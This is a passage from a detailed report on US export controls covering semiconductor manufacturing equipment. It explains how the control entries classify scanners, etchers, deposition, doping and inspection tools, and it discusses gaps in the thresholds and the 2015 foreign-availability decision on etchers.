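| ASML NXT:2050i | Immersion | 1.0 | 3B001.f.1.b |
| ASML NXT:2000i | Immersion | 1.4 | 3B001.f.1.b |
| Nikon NSR-S635E | Immersion | probably 1.2 to 1.5 | probably 3B001.f.1.b |
| ASML NXT:1980Di | Immersion | 1.6 | 3B993.f.1 |
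| ASML NXT:1965Ci | Immersion | 2.5 | 3B991 |
| ASML NXT:1470 | Dry DUV | no test | 3B991 |

The numbers for the NXT:2000i and NXT:2050i are from Raaijmakers, and the one for the NXT:1965Ci is from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1965Ci* page. Nikon's is an estimate based on the matched overlay of about 2.1 nm it advertises for the NSR-S635E and on ASML's matched figures, which are 1.4 to 1.8 times its single-machine ones. Canon doesn't make immersion scanners, and its conventional machines use longer wavelengths that put them in 3B991.

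The NXT:2150i belongs with the NXT:2100i, because ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2150i* page describes it as that model's successor, with 15% better overlay on product wafers. The NXT:1980Fi probably belongs with the NXT:1980Di, because ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page lists the same matched overlay of 2.5 nm.

The thresholds are so close to the specifications of ASML's machines that BIS probably chose them with particular models in mind. The 1.50 nm threshold falls between the NXT:2000i and the NXT:1980Di, 0.1 nm from each. The 2.40 nm threshold excludes the NXT:1965Ci by 0.1 nm.

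Because the margin is so small, the NXT:1980Di's classification depends on which overlay figure is used. When the machine came out, ASML (2015) said it had demonstrated an overlay of 1.2 nm, which would put it in the stricter entry. The 1.6 nm on the product page is an upper limit that the machine should stay within. BIS's definition refers to a "maximum" overlay value, which seems to mean the upper limit, but it isn't explicit. The definition also doesn't cover software. Graphien suggested that ASML might keep selling the NXT:1980Di in China with software that limits its overlay performance, a restriction the company could later remove.

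A DUV scanner must meet both the resolution test and the overlay test to fall under 3B001 or 3B993, so an old immersion scanner with poor overlay is outside both entries however fine its resolution. Graphien also worried that the new K would ban every immersion scanner, even models that ASML stopped making over a decade ago, but that reading treats the resolution test as sufficient on its own. A proposal to control all immersion scanners would cover those with poor overlay too.

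A more serious objection is that the NXT:1980Di is good enough for 7 nm chips. In 2018, AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* reported that ASML used an overlay requirement of 3.5 nm for product wafers at 7 nm, of which the scanner could account for 2.5 nm. The NXT:1980D machines could meet that. At 5 nm, the requirement for product wafers fell to 2.4 nm. A 7 nm fab that keeps its critical layers on one scanner also gets better overlay than the matched-machine figure. Graphien notes that ASML's immersion machines run more than 97% of the time, so relying on a single one is less risky than it sounds.

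BIS doesn't dispute that these scanners can help make advanced chips, but it points out that fabs also need them for older ones. ASML supports that point, saying that customers use its NXT:1980Fi for moderately demanding layers in both advanced and mature chips. The arrangement therefore relies on exporters and BIS knowing what a buyer makes, and on the machine staying with that buyer.

Dry scanners are also useful to advanced fabs. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* page says that a chip may have one or two complicated layers that need EUV, while older equipment such as dry scanners can often print the rest. The newest processors have more EUV layers than that, but a fab that uses EUV still needs good DUV machines, and the patterns from both have to line up. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* page advertises a product overlay of 2.5 nm between that machine and ASML's EUV scanners.

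### Upgrades and nanoimprint

A fab can also upgrade a scanner it already owns. BIS addressed this in 3B993.f.3, which covers items designed or modified to increase a controlled scanner's output, in wafers per hour, by more than 1%. On a machine that processes 275 wafers an hour, 1% is fewer than three wafers. The limit applies to the average over any time interval, so a part that only shortens stoppages might count. Speed matters because multipatterning uses so much scanner time. The preamble describes f.3 as a control on DUV productivity, but the text refers to all of 3B001.f.1, which includes EUV machines.

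The heading of 3B993, as published in December 2024, covered only equipment. Base's *ECCN 3B993*, an undated, unofficial copy of the entry, adds "specially designed" components and accessories. BIS seems to have widened the heading since then, which would extend it to spare parts and upgrade kits that don't make a machine faster.

Nanoimprint machines press a patterned template into liquid resist, harden the resist with ultraviolet light, and lift the template off. They have no lens, so the MRF formula doesn't apply to them, and BIS classifies them by overlay alone in its two newest paragraphs. Paragraph 3B001.f.5 covers machines with an overlay below 1.5 nm, and 3B993.f.2 covers those above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm. BIS considers both groups capable of producing advanced-node chips.

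Canon launched the best-known machine of this kind, the FPA-1200NZ2C, in October 2023. Canon says the machine can print lines 14 nm wide, and its engineers have reported a single-machine overlay of about 2.5 nm, which fits 3B993.f.2. But the older 3B001.f.2 already covers any imprint machine that can produce features of 45 nm or less, so an exporter would need a licence to send one from the United States to China. The new paragraphs, f.2 and f.5, probably matter more for the rules on foreign-made tools, which treat the two differently.

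Some machines write patterns directly on the wafer with an electron beam, without a mask or template. 3B001.f.4 covers them if the beam is no wider than 15 nm or the overlay error is below 27 nm. The overlay limit is far looser than the one for scanners. Writing a pattern bit by bit is too slow for mass production, but it suits research and small batches.

### Masks, pellicles and resist tools for EUV

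BIS also controls much of what a fab needs to run an EUV scanner. The mask starts as a blank, a plate of low-defect glass that barely expands when heated. Alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon on the blank reflect the EUV light. Paragraph 3B001.j covers the blanks, and 3B001.k covers the machines that deposit the reflecting layers. The mask maker then writes the pattern, typically with an electron beam. Paragraph 3B001.f.3 covers mask-writing machines that meet certain limits on spot size and placement error.

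Finished EUV masks have their own paragraph, 3B001.q, which BIS added in 2024. Its destination rules are stricter than those for scanners. An exporter needs a licence to send these masks to any country, unless an exception for countries with equivalent controls applies. Other paragraphs control masks for DUV scanners, mainly those for particular controlled chips.

A pellicle is a thin membrane that sits just above the mask and catches dust. Dust there is out of focus, so it doesn't print on the wafer. EUV pellicles are hard to make because almost every material absorbs EUV light, and they have to survive intense heating while staying extremely thin. Paragraph 3B001.l covers EUV pellicles, and 3B001.m covers the equipment for making them. If a pellicle is already mounted on a mask, BIS treats the two together as a mask.

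Paragraph 3B001.n covers equipment designed to coat, deposit, bake or develop photoresist formulated for EUV. Similar equipment designed for DUV resist falls outside this paragraph.

BIS justifies these controls by saying that masks and pellicles are critical to EUV and that EUV makes very small features possible. A Chinese fab without an EUV scanner has little use for an EUV pellicle, so the controls would matter most if China built its own scanner. Chinese engineers would then also have to develop the masks, pellicles and resist equipment, or find another supplier, before they could use the scanner for production.

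The December 2024 rule also added 3B001.r, which covers machines for "pattern shaping". These machines aim ions or other particles at an angle to trim or stretch a pattern that an EUV scanner has already printed. The American toolmaker Applied Materials sells one under the name Sculpta. It can lengthen features in one direction, bringing their ends closer together than a single EUV exposure could, so the fab can avoid a second exposure.

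## Etch, deposition and other wafer-processing tools

A scanner prints a pattern in photoresist, and other machines turn that pattern into transistors, wires and memory cells by adding material, removing it or changing its properties. BIS mostly describes these other machines by what they produce, such as a hole of a certain depth and width or a film with certain electrical properties, because no single measure ranks them the way resolution and overlay rank scanners. The strictest paragraphs are in 3B001 and apply to every buyer in China, while the controls in 3B993 and 3B994 depend largely on who the buyer is.

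### The gate-all-around transistor

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds several thin silicon sheets stacked vertically. To make the sheets, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon germanium, cuts the stack into narrow strips, and dissolves the silicon germanium. The silicon layers stay in place, held at their ends, and the gate material later fills the gaps between them.

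The layers grow by epitaxy, in which each new layer of atoms continues the crystal beneath it. Paragraph 3B001.a.4 covers machines designed to grow silicon or silicon germanium this way, if they have a chamber for cleaning the wafer first and a growth chamber designed to run at 685 °C or below. Cleaning removes oxide that would disrupt the crystal, and the lower temperature limits how much germanium drifts into the silicon and blurs the boundary. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security deleted a condition about the chamber's atmosphere so that the paragraph would cover machines with similar performance regardless of design. Some of the covered machines may also be useful for making older chips, since Intel was already growing silicon germanium in its 90 nm planar transistors in 2003.

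The fab cuts the stack with an anisotropic etcher, which removes material mainly in one direction. The machine turns a gas into plasma, a mixture of charged and reactive particles, and drives the charged ones straight down at the wafer. Paragraph 3B001.c.1.c identifies the advanced versions by three pieces of hardware:

- a radio-frequency power source that can pulse
- gas valves that switch in less than 300 milliseconds
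- a chuck with at least 20 separately controlled temperature elements, which even out the etching across the wafer

Fast valves matter for atomic-layer etching, in which one gas loosens the top layer of atoms and another step removes it. If each cycle removes 0.5 nm and involves two gas changes, etching 50 nm takes 200 changes. If each change takes as long as the valve takes to switch, the changes total 60 seconds per wafer with a 300-millisecond valve and 100 seconds with a 500-millisecond valve.

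Removing the silicon germanium requires an isotropic etch, which works in all directions and can reach sideways between the sheets. The etch must leave the silicon almost untouched. BIS controls machines with a selectivity of at least 100:1, meaning they remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. Paragraph 3B001.c.1.a covers isotropic dry etchers that meet this threshold, and 3B001.c.2 covers wet ones.

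If the sheets are 30 nm wide and 5 nm thick, the etch has to travel 15 nm from each side to meet in the middle. At a selectivity of 100:1, the silicon exposed longest loses about 0.15 nm from each surface, roughly one layer of atoms. At 10:1, it would lose 1.5 nm from each surface, more than half the sheet's thickness in total.

The dry etchers in c.1.a and c.1.c need a licence for every destination, unless the exception for countries with equivalent controls applies. The wet etchers in c.2 need one only for Macau and the D:5 countries, although they do the same job as the dry etchers in c.1.a. The difference probably comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), the September rule that matched controls in partner countries.

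The transistor also needs insulating spacers that separate the gate from the parts next to it. A good spacer has a low dielectric constant, k, which measures how much charge builds up between conductors separated by an insulator. Two paragraphs cover machines that deposit suitable films of silicon and carbon into narrow gaps, using reactive particles made outside the main chamber. Paragraph 3B001.d.14 applies to films with a k below 4.4, in gaps under 35 nm wide that repeat at a pitch under 45 nm. Paragraph 3B993.d.1 has looser limits: a k below 5.3, gaps under 70 nm wide and a pitch under 100 nm. Both apply only to gaps more than five times as deep as they are wide.

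To form the gate, the fab has to coat each sheet on all sides. It uses atomic-layer deposition (ALD), which feeds in chemicals one at a time so that each reacts only with the exposed surface and the film grows evenly. Paragraph 3B001.d.8 covers ALD machines that deposit titanium aluminium carbide, a metal layer that helps set the voltage at which the transistor switches on.

#### Doping and heating

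The doping and heating tools for these transistors are in the entries with lighter controls. An ordinary ion implanter fires a beam of atoms into the wafer in one direction, so it can miss the sides of upright structures. In plasma doping, the wafer sits in a plasma containing the atoms, and electrical pulses draw them into all the exposed surfaces. Paragraph 3B993.b.1 covers plasma doping machines for 300 mm wafers.

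Paragraph 3B994.b.2 covers three kinds of beam implanter for 300 mm wafers:

- a beam current between 1 microamp and 5 milliamps, with an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts (keV)
- a current above 5 milliamps, with an energy below 5 keV
- a beam angle accurate to 0.1 degrees or better, whatever the current and energy

Higher energy drives the atoms deeper, and higher current implants them faster. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the second kind as having high energy and low current, but the regulation specifies low energy and high current. The regulation makes more sense, because BIS also says these machines implant atoms at a shallow depth, which takes low energy. The stricter 3B001.b mostly concerns implants of hydrogen, helium, oxygen and silicon, which are more useful for making special wafers than for doping transistors.

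Paragraph 3B993.o.2 covers annealing machines that use lamps or lasers to heat a wafer above 1,000 °C for less than 2 milliseconds. Atoms implanted in the wafer diffuse a distance that grows with the square root of time, so cutting the heating time from one second to one millisecond at the same temperature reduces that distance by a factor of about 30. BIS created this control in December 2024. The annealing tools that BIS moved out of 3B001 instead soften metal in a vacuum so that it flows into gaps in the wiring.

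### Wires and the insulation between them

Copper has been the standard metal for chip wiring since around 2000, but its atoms can diffuse into the surrounding insulator and damage the chip. Fabs prevent this by lining each trench with a barrier before filling it with copper. The barrier can't get much thinner, so it takes up a larger share of each wire as wires shrink. In a trench 12 nm wide, a lining of 3 nm on each side leaves half the width for copper.

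Most of 3B001.d concerns machines for depositing cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum and ruthenium. In bulk, these metals conduct less well than copper, but they need a thinner barrier or none, and can conduct better in the narrowest wires and contacts. A contact is a metal plug that joins a transistor to the wires above it.

| Metal | Main processes in 3B001.d |
|---|---|
| Cobalt | Plating (d.1); filling from a gas (d.2.a); selective growth on copper (d.4.b) |
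| Tungsten | Selective filling from the bottom up (d.2.b); ALD to fill a whole wire, or in channels under 40 nm wide (d.7); films with little fluorine (d.10); growth without a barrier (d.12.a); physical deposition into holes at least three times as deep as they are wide (d.20) |
| Molybdenum | Selective growth without a barrier (d.12.b); ALD from a heated source (d.18) |
| Ruthenium | Deposition from a carbon-based compound between 20 and 500 °C (d.13); ALD from a heated source (d.18) |
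| Copper | Physical deposition over a thin layer of cobalt or ruthenium (d.4.d) |

Paragraph d.18 is aimed at memory chips, where molybdenum and ruthenium can replace higher-resistance metals. It covers ALD machines designed to keep the metal source above 75 °C and to use a hydrogen-containing gas at a pressure of at least 4 kilopascals. A machine still falls under d.18 if its metal source is located elsewhere, such as in the separate "sub-fab" where some fabs keep toxic chemicals.

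BIS found it hard to write these paragraphs narrowly enough. Its first version, in October 2022, covered machines that could fill gaps with cobalt or tungsten and leave almost no voids. One company pointed out that fabs had used this kind of tungsten deposition for more than two decades, on chips at 90 nm and larger. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) narrowed the tungsten part to selective bottom-up filling. It also dropped a paragraph on thin cobalt layers after hearing that the paragraph covered machines widely used for 65 nm chips. After another commenter pointed out that the original text didn't cover plating cobalt without an electric current, BIS added that method.

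In the same round of comments, a company argued that the wording of what became 3B001.d.11 covered tools that had made older chips for more than a decade. BIS kept the paragraph at first but later deleted it, in December 2024, because the agency had concluded that it didn't cover the intended machines and that other paragraphs did.

The insulation between wires also limits a chip's speed. Neighbouring wires store charge between them, and each signal has to build up or drain that charge before it gets through. Insulators with a low dielectric constant (k) reduce this delay. Silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, has a k of about 3.9. Paragraph 3B001.d.15 covers machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nm between wires with a material whose k is below 3.3.

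Some films reach a low k only after curing with ultraviolet light. Paragraph 3B001.d.17 covers machines that deposit and cure such a film on the same platform, which keeps the film away from moist air. The film must have a k below 3.0 and be between 6 and 20 nm thick, over metal with a pitch below 24 nm.

That pitch is tighter than a 5 nm-class process requires, so a fab making 7 nm chips does not need a machine designed for wires this close together. Paragraph d.17 probably does more to slow a fab's move to more advanced chips than to limit the chips it can make today.

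### The DRAM cell

A DRAM cell stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, two conductors with a thin insulator between them. The amount of charge it can hold depends on the area of the conductors, and on the insulator's k and thickness:

capacitance ∝ k × area ÷ thickness

Chipmakers want small cells with large capacitors, so they build the capacitors vertically. They etch a deep, narrow hole in an insulating layer and coat its walls with the conductors and insulator. The wall area of a round hole is four times its aspect ratio (depth divided by width) multiplied by the area of its opening. A hole with an aspect ratio of 30:1 therefore has a wall area about 120 times the area of a flat capacitor that fits in the opening.

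Paragraph 3B993.c.2 covers etchers for 300 mm wafers that can make holes in insulators with a depth-to-width ratio above 30:1 and openings under 40 nm. A 40 nm hole at that ratio is 1.2 micrometres deep. Paragraph 3B993.c.1 extends to openings of up to 100 nm, but only for machines that also have pulsed power and valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds. The c.1 etchers are among the tools that BIS moved out of 3B001 in December 2024. Chipmakers need similar etchers to make holes through the many layers of flash memory.

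Photoresist wears away too quickly to mask the long etch that a hole this deep needs, so the fab transfers the pattern to a carbon hard mask, a dense film that resists the plasma better. Paragraph 3B001.d.5 covers machines that use plasma to deposit carbon films more than 2 micrometres thick and denser than 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) forms a film from reacting gases, and paragraph 3B993.d.3 covers any CVD machine designed to deposit carbon denser than 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre.

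BIS justifies the 3B993 control on the grounds that carbon masks are important for multipatterning. Multipatterning masks are usually much thinner than 2 micrometres, so machines designed only for them fall under 3B993.d.3. The thick films described in 3B001.d.5 are more useful for making deep holes in memory chips.

As the capacitor's walls shrink, the fab needs an insulator with a higher k to store the same charge. It also has to coat the hole evenly to the bottom. BIS has two paragraphs for this:

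- 3B993.d.4: films with a k above 35 in holes deeper than 50:1, which BIS regards as typical of advanced DRAM.
- 3B001.d.19: films with a k above 40 in holes deeper than 200:1, which it associates with 3D DRAM, a design that stacks memory cells in layers.

Both paragraphs require the machine to inject "more than two" liquid precursors, the chemicals that carry the metals. But in the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes films that need two metal precursors. Strontium titanate, a well-known candidate for DRAM capacitors, contains only two metals and has a dielectric constant (k) well above 40. Read literally, neither paragraph of the December 2024 text would cover a machine that injects exactly two precursors to make it.

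Surface tension can also pull tall, thin structures together as the wafer dries. Supercritical drying avoids this by replacing the liquid with carbon dioxide above about 31 °C and 74 times atmospheric pressure, where carbon dioxide has no boundary between liquid and gas and therefore no surface tension. The fab then lowers the pressure, and the carbon dioxide leaves as a gas.

Paragraph 3B001.p.4 covers machines that clean wafers one at a time and dry them either this way or by sublimation, in which a solid supports the structures and then turns directly into gas. Paragraph 3B001.p.2 covers a different method, which treats the surfaces so that the liquid pulls on them less. BIS put machines that remove surface oxide with a dry process in 3B993.p.3, which has lighter controls.

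### Holes through stacked memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs much larger holes, called through-silicon vias, which are a few micrometres wide and run through a whole thinned die. The fab etches the holes partway into the wafer from the front, insulates them and fills them with copper. It then attaches the wafer to a support, grinds down the back, and etches away silicon there until the ends of the copper stick out.

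Paragraph 3B001.c.4 covers machines that etch vias with an aspect ratio of at least 10:1, a silicon etch rate above 7 micrometres a minute, and a depth variation across the wafer of 2% or less. BIS believes older packaging processes don't use vias this deep relative to their width. At these thresholds, vias 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep take about seven minutes to etch, and their depths can vary by about 1 micrometre across the wafer. If the depths vary too much, the final etch exposes some vias and leaves others buried.

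A machine has to meet all three conditions to be covered by c.4, so a fab could avoid the control by making the same vias with a machine just below the speed limit. Etching at 6.5 micrometres a minute instead of 7 would take only about 8% longer, and the fab could buy a few more machines to keep up its output. The text also doesn't specify what kind of hole the exporter should measure the speed in. Etching usually slows down as a hole gets deeper relative to its width, so the same machine could be above the limit in a shallow hole and below it in a deep one.

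The final step is the reveal etch, covered by 3B001.c.3. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven in thickness, so the machine must be able to remove more silicon where the wafer is thicker. It must also detect when the vias appear and have at least two independent power sources and two independent gas sources. Paragraph c.3 defines the machine only by its features and functions, while the other etch paragraph for packaging sets numerical limits.

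### Three tiers and a worked example

BIS reserves the newer paragraphs of 3B001 for advanced-node tools and puts tools that also have ordinary uses in 3B993 and 3B994. Entry 3B991 covers many of the remaining machines for making electronics. An exporter has to check the entries in that order, because 3B991 excludes anything the others cover.

BIS gives almost the same reason for 3B993 as for 3B994, and doesn't explain why it needed both. Unlike 3B993, 3B994 covers only equipment designed for volume production. A machine that accepts a standard sealed carrier of wafers qualifies, while a small laboratory implanter loaded by hand probably doesn't. Some rules on foreign-made tools are also stricter for 3B993.

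A hypothetical toolmaker offers an anisotropic plasma etcher for silicon that processes 300 mm wafers one at a time. Its data sheet lists pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in 250 milliseconds, a chuck with 24 separately controlled heaters, and an operating pressure of 2 pascals.

The exporter begins with 3B001.c.1.c. The machine meets all three conditions because it has pulsed power, valves faster than 300 milliseconds and at least 20 heaters. If it had missed one, the exporter would have moved on to 3B993.c.3, which also requires pulsed power but allows valves of up to 500 milliseconds and as few as 10 heaters. The last entry to check would have been 3B991.b.1.h, which covers computer-controlled etchers that process one wafer at a time at 26.66 pascals or less.

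| Change to the data sheet | Entry |
|---|---|
| None | 3B001.c.1.c |
| 19 heaters instead of 24 | 3B993.c.3 |
| Valves that switch in 350 ms | 3B993.c.3 |
| 9 heaters | 3B991.b.1.h |
| Valves that switch in 500 ms | 3B991.b.1.h |
| Power that can't pulse | 3B991.b.1.h |
| 9 heaters, but designed to etch insulators at 40:1 with 80 nm openings | 3B993.c.1 |

Cutting an etcher's heaters from 20 to 19 would probably make little difference to the chips, but it would replace a worldwide licence requirement with one that depends largely on the buyer. The intermediate tier makes this kind of redesign less attractive, because a toolmaker that wants to get its etcher into 3B991 by removing heaters has to go below 10 and would lose much more precision.

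The toolmaker could also keep all 24 heaters and wire them in pairs, so the customer could control only 12 separately. The machine would then seem to fall under 3B993.c.3, even though someone could later rewire it. Selling the better chuck as a spare part wouldn't avoid the stricter entry, because 3B001 includes components specially designed for the machines it covers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government called for closing loopholes in the controls on chipmaking sub-systems. BIS planned to carry out the plan's export measures by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

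### Who makes the tools

A few American and Japanese companies dominate most of these markets. The main exceptions are ASM International, a Dutch company that is strong in ALD and epitaxy, and a growing group of Chinese toolmakers.

| Tool | Main suppliers outside China | Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon and silicon germanium epitaxy | Applied Materials (US), ASM International (Netherlands) | Naura |
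| Plasma etch | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan), Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura |
| Etch for through-silicon vias | Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA's SPTS (UK) | AMEC, Naura |
| CVD, including carbon masks | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Piotech, Naura |
| ALD | ASM International, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, Kokusai Electric (Japan) | Naura, Piotech |
| Physical deposition of metals | Applied Materials, Ulvac (Japan) | Naura |
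| Metal plating | Lam Research, Applied Materials | ACM Research (Shanghai) |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US), Sumitomo Heavy Industries (Japan) | Kingstone |
| Millisecond annealing | Applied Materials, Veeco (US), Screen (Japan) | E-Town, through its US subsidiary Mattson |
| Cleaning and drying | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research, Semes (South Korea) | ACM Research (Shanghai), Naura |

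A Chinese company in the table sells tools of that general type, but they may not meet the thresholds in 3B001. No company in the table monopolizes a whole category of tools, as ASML does with EUV scanners. If the United States restricted only its own exports, Chinese fabs could buy many of the same types of tool from Japan. The controls therefore depend on allied governments imposing similar rules, or on US rules that cover tools made abroad.

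### The 2015 decision on etchers

BIS has relaxed an etch control before because China could get the machines elsewhere. In 2014, 3B001.c covered anisotropic plasma etchers designed or optimised to make features of 65 nm or less within certain limits on uniformity, according to Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review*. The control came from the Wassenaar list. That July, SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment and materials companies, told BIS that Chinese companies were making comparable machines.

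The claim led to a foreign availability assessment, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks whether buyers can get a controlled item outside the United States. These assessments aim to reduce the licensing burden where foreign supply has made a control ineffective, according to BIS's *Office of Technology Evaluation* page. Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* reported that BIS hadn't conducted one in more than 20 years.

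BIS officials went to China and visited a company that made etchers meeting the 3B001.c specifications, as well as a foundry that used a Chinese-made etcher. In a February 2015 Federal Register notice, the under secretary in charge of BIS announced that China had a non-US source of comparable etchers in sufficient quantity, so keeping the control would be ineffective. The notice doesn't name the manufacturer, which was probably AMEC. It gives no test results or production figures, so outsiders can't tell how good the Chinese machines were.

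The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) couldn't remove the item from the Wassenaar list without the other members' agreement, so it asked the State Department to submit a proposal. In the meantime, it let companies ship the etchers to civilian customers in countries such as China under an existing licence exception. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made that change in May 2015. One sentence in its preamble mistakenly says the etchers no longer warrant the exception, when the rule had just made them eligible for it. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) revised 3B001 again after the next Wassenaar meeting and probably deleted the old etch control.

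The old control was vulnerable because it treated every etcher below 65 nm alike. A Chinese machine that barely qualified could count as comparable to the controlled equipment, even if the best American machines were much better. Leading fabs were already making 14 nm chips by then. BIS could have proposed a stricter threshold that kept the control on the best etchers. It did this for scanners in the same May 2015 rule, lowering the resolution threshold from 95 nm to the present 45 nm because both scanners and militarily significant chips had advanced.

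The current etch paragraphs are much narrower, so a Chinese etcher good enough for 65 nm chips no longer undermines the case for controlling the best American etchers. The 2015 finding therefore isn't evidence that China can now make the machines in 3B001.c. But BIS has to keep revising the thresholds as foreign machines improve, and narrow paragraphs are easier to design around.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still considers foreign availability in its rules. Companies commenting on the October 2022 rule objected that foreign suppliers already sold some of the tools in 3B090. BIS responded in October 2023 and asked for further comments on how availability had changed. Since December 2024, it has also had a policy of reviewing some sales of foreign-made tools to listed Chinese companies case by case, generally when another foreign-made tool does the same job and doesn't need a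 licence under the same rules.

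## Inspection, measurement and test equipment

A fab uses three kinds of equipment to check its work. Inspection machines look for defects, such as particles, broken wires and missing holes. Metrology machines measure intended features, such as the width of a line, the thickness of a film or the alignment of two layers. Electrical testers send signals through a chip and check that it responds correctly.

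Fabs inspect and measure wafers throughout production so they can adjust a faulty machine or reprint a layer before they spoil more wafers. Electrical testing comes after the circuits are complete. It lets manufacturers repair some memory chips using spare rows of cells, but its main purpose is to keep bad chips out of products. US controls are much stricter for the best inspection and measurement machines than for testers.

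### How defects reduce yield

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest standard formula, the Poisson model, assumes that serious defects land at random and that a single one ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−A × D)

A is the chip's area in square centimetres, D is the number of serious defects per square centimetre, and e is about 2.718. The table compares a phone processor of 100 mm² with an AI chip of 800 mm², assuming a 300 mm wafer holds 640 phone processors or 64 AI chips.

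| Defects per cm² | Phone processor: yield | Phone processor: working chips per wafer | AI chip: yield | AI chip: working chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 579 | 45% | 29 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 524 | 20% | 13 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 388 | 2% | 1 |

Cutting the defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 gives a fab about 10% more phone processors, but more than twice as many AI chips.

Large chips usually do better than this in practice. Defects tend to cluster, so several may land on the same chip and leave others untouched. A common correction for clustering is:

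yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the AI chip's yield at 0.2 defects per square centimetre is 31% instead of 20%. Designers also include spare processor cores, so they can switch off a damaged one and still sell the chip.

Inspection improves yield mainly by helping fabs find faults sooner. Suppose an etcher that handles 200 wafers a day starts shedding particles and raises the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2. By the Poisson formula, the fab loses about 16 working AI chips per wafer. If inspection reveals the fault after one day, the fab loses about 3,200 chips. If the fault goes unnoticed until the wafers reach electrical testing 60 days later, it loses about 192,000.

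### Which entry covers what

The right-hand column shows which Chinese buyers need a licence because of the machine's classification alone. Other rules on end uses and end users can still apply.

| Equipment | Entry | Licence for China |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer inspection for defects of 21 nm or less | 3B993.q.1 | Footnote 5 entities |
| Certain wafer-shape and overlay tools | 3B993.q.2 | Footnote 5 entities |
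| Optical measurement of non-planar transistors | 3B994.q.3 | Footnote 5 entities |
| Inspection of EUV masks and mask blanks | 3B002.c | All buyers |
| Testers for certain microwave devices | 3B002.a, 3B002.b | All buyers |
| Certain electron microscopes for imaging chips | 3B903 | All buyers |
| Many other inspection, measuring and test machines | 3B992 | None |

Footnote 5 entities are organisations on the Entity List that BIS has marked as tied to advanced-node production.

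BIS usually justifies exempting other buyers by saying that fabs also need the equipment for older chips. That reason is plausible for the 21 nm threshold. A common rule of thumb is that a defect can ruin a circuit once it is about half as wide as the circuit's wires. A 7 nm-class process has wires about 20 nm wide, so defects of about 10 nm matter. Defects of 21 nm matter when wires are about 42 nm wide, which is close to the width in an ordinary 28 nm process.

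### Finding defects on a wafer

Finding a 21 nm defect on a 300 mm wafer is like finding a 2 cm coin in a circle 300 km across. Paragraph 3B993.q.1 covers machines designed to do this on patterned wafers of 300 mm or more, if they have at least one of these features:

- a light source with a wavelength below 400 nm
- an electron beam with a resolution of 1.65 nm or better
- a cold field emission electron source
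- two or more electron-beam sources

An optical machine can't form a sharp image of a defect so much smaller than the wavelength, so it compares the light scattered from the same place on neighbouring chips and flags any difference. For an isolated particle this small, the scattered light is proportional to the sixth power of the particle's diameter and inversely proportional to the fourth power of the wavelength. Halving the diameter therefore cuts the signal to 1/64, while halving the wavelength makes it 16 times as strong, which is why short wavelengths are so useful. Some machines use a broadband plasma lamp with an adjustable wavelength, and the Bureau of Industry and Security counts a lamp that can be tuned both above and below 400 nm as meeting the condition.

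Electron beams give much sharper images than optical machines but are slow. At 10 nm per pixel, a full wafer has about 700 trillion pixels, and a single beam recording 100 million pixels a second would need around 80 days. Fabs therefore use electron beams to inspect small samples or to look more closely at places an optical machine has flagged.

The last two features in the list give electron-beam machines sharper images or faster scanning. A cold field emission source uses a strong electric field to pull electrons from an unheated tip. The electrons leave with nearly equal energies, which makes them easier to focus. A machine with several sources can scan different areas at once. Some machines instead split one source into many beams, but the condition is based on the number of sources, so these machines would have to meet one of the other conditions to fall under q.1.

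The paragraph also doesn't define how to measure the 21 nm limit. A machine can find smaller defects on a smooth, simple layer than on a rough or crowded one, so two exporters could reasonably rate similar machines differently.

### Measuring alignment and shape

Fabs measure overlay after they develop the photoresist, when they can still strip it and print the layer again. They may measure it again after etching, which is too late to fix that wafer but helps them correct the scanner for the next one. Paragraph 3B993.q.2.b covers machines that measure overlay or focus on product wafers at either stage, with an overlay measurement accuracy of 0.5 nm or better. That is about a fifth of the 2.4 nm overlay requirement that AnandTech reported for 5 nm chips.

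The machine must also either be designed to fit into a track (the equipment that coats and develops the photoresist) or be able to change wavelength and take a measurement in less than 25 milliseconds. The regulation requires only one of these features, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble describes the machines as if they needed both.

Etching and polishing can leave an alignment mark lopsided, which makes it seem to shift by an amount that depends on the wavelength used to measure it. Comparing several wavelengths helps separate this false shift from a real one. Measuring 50 marks at four wavelengths each takes 5 seconds at 25 milliseconds per measurement, or 20 seconds at 100 milliseconds. A fast scanner finishes a wafer every 13 seconds, so only the 25-millisecond machine could check every wafer without falling behind.

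Paragraph 3B993.q.2.a covers stand-alone machines that measure a wafer's shape before exposure. Thin films pull on a wafer and bend it, and the pattern distorts slightly when the scanner clamps the wafer flat. If the fab knows the shape in advance, it can program the scanner to compensate.

The paragraph applies to measurements for EUV machines and for DUV machines with a numerical aperture above 1.3, regardless of the scanner's own overlay. It therefore includes equipment for improving older immersion scanners that are themselves lightly controlled, such as ASML's NXT:1965Ci. This fits BIS's concern about multipatterning on older scanners.

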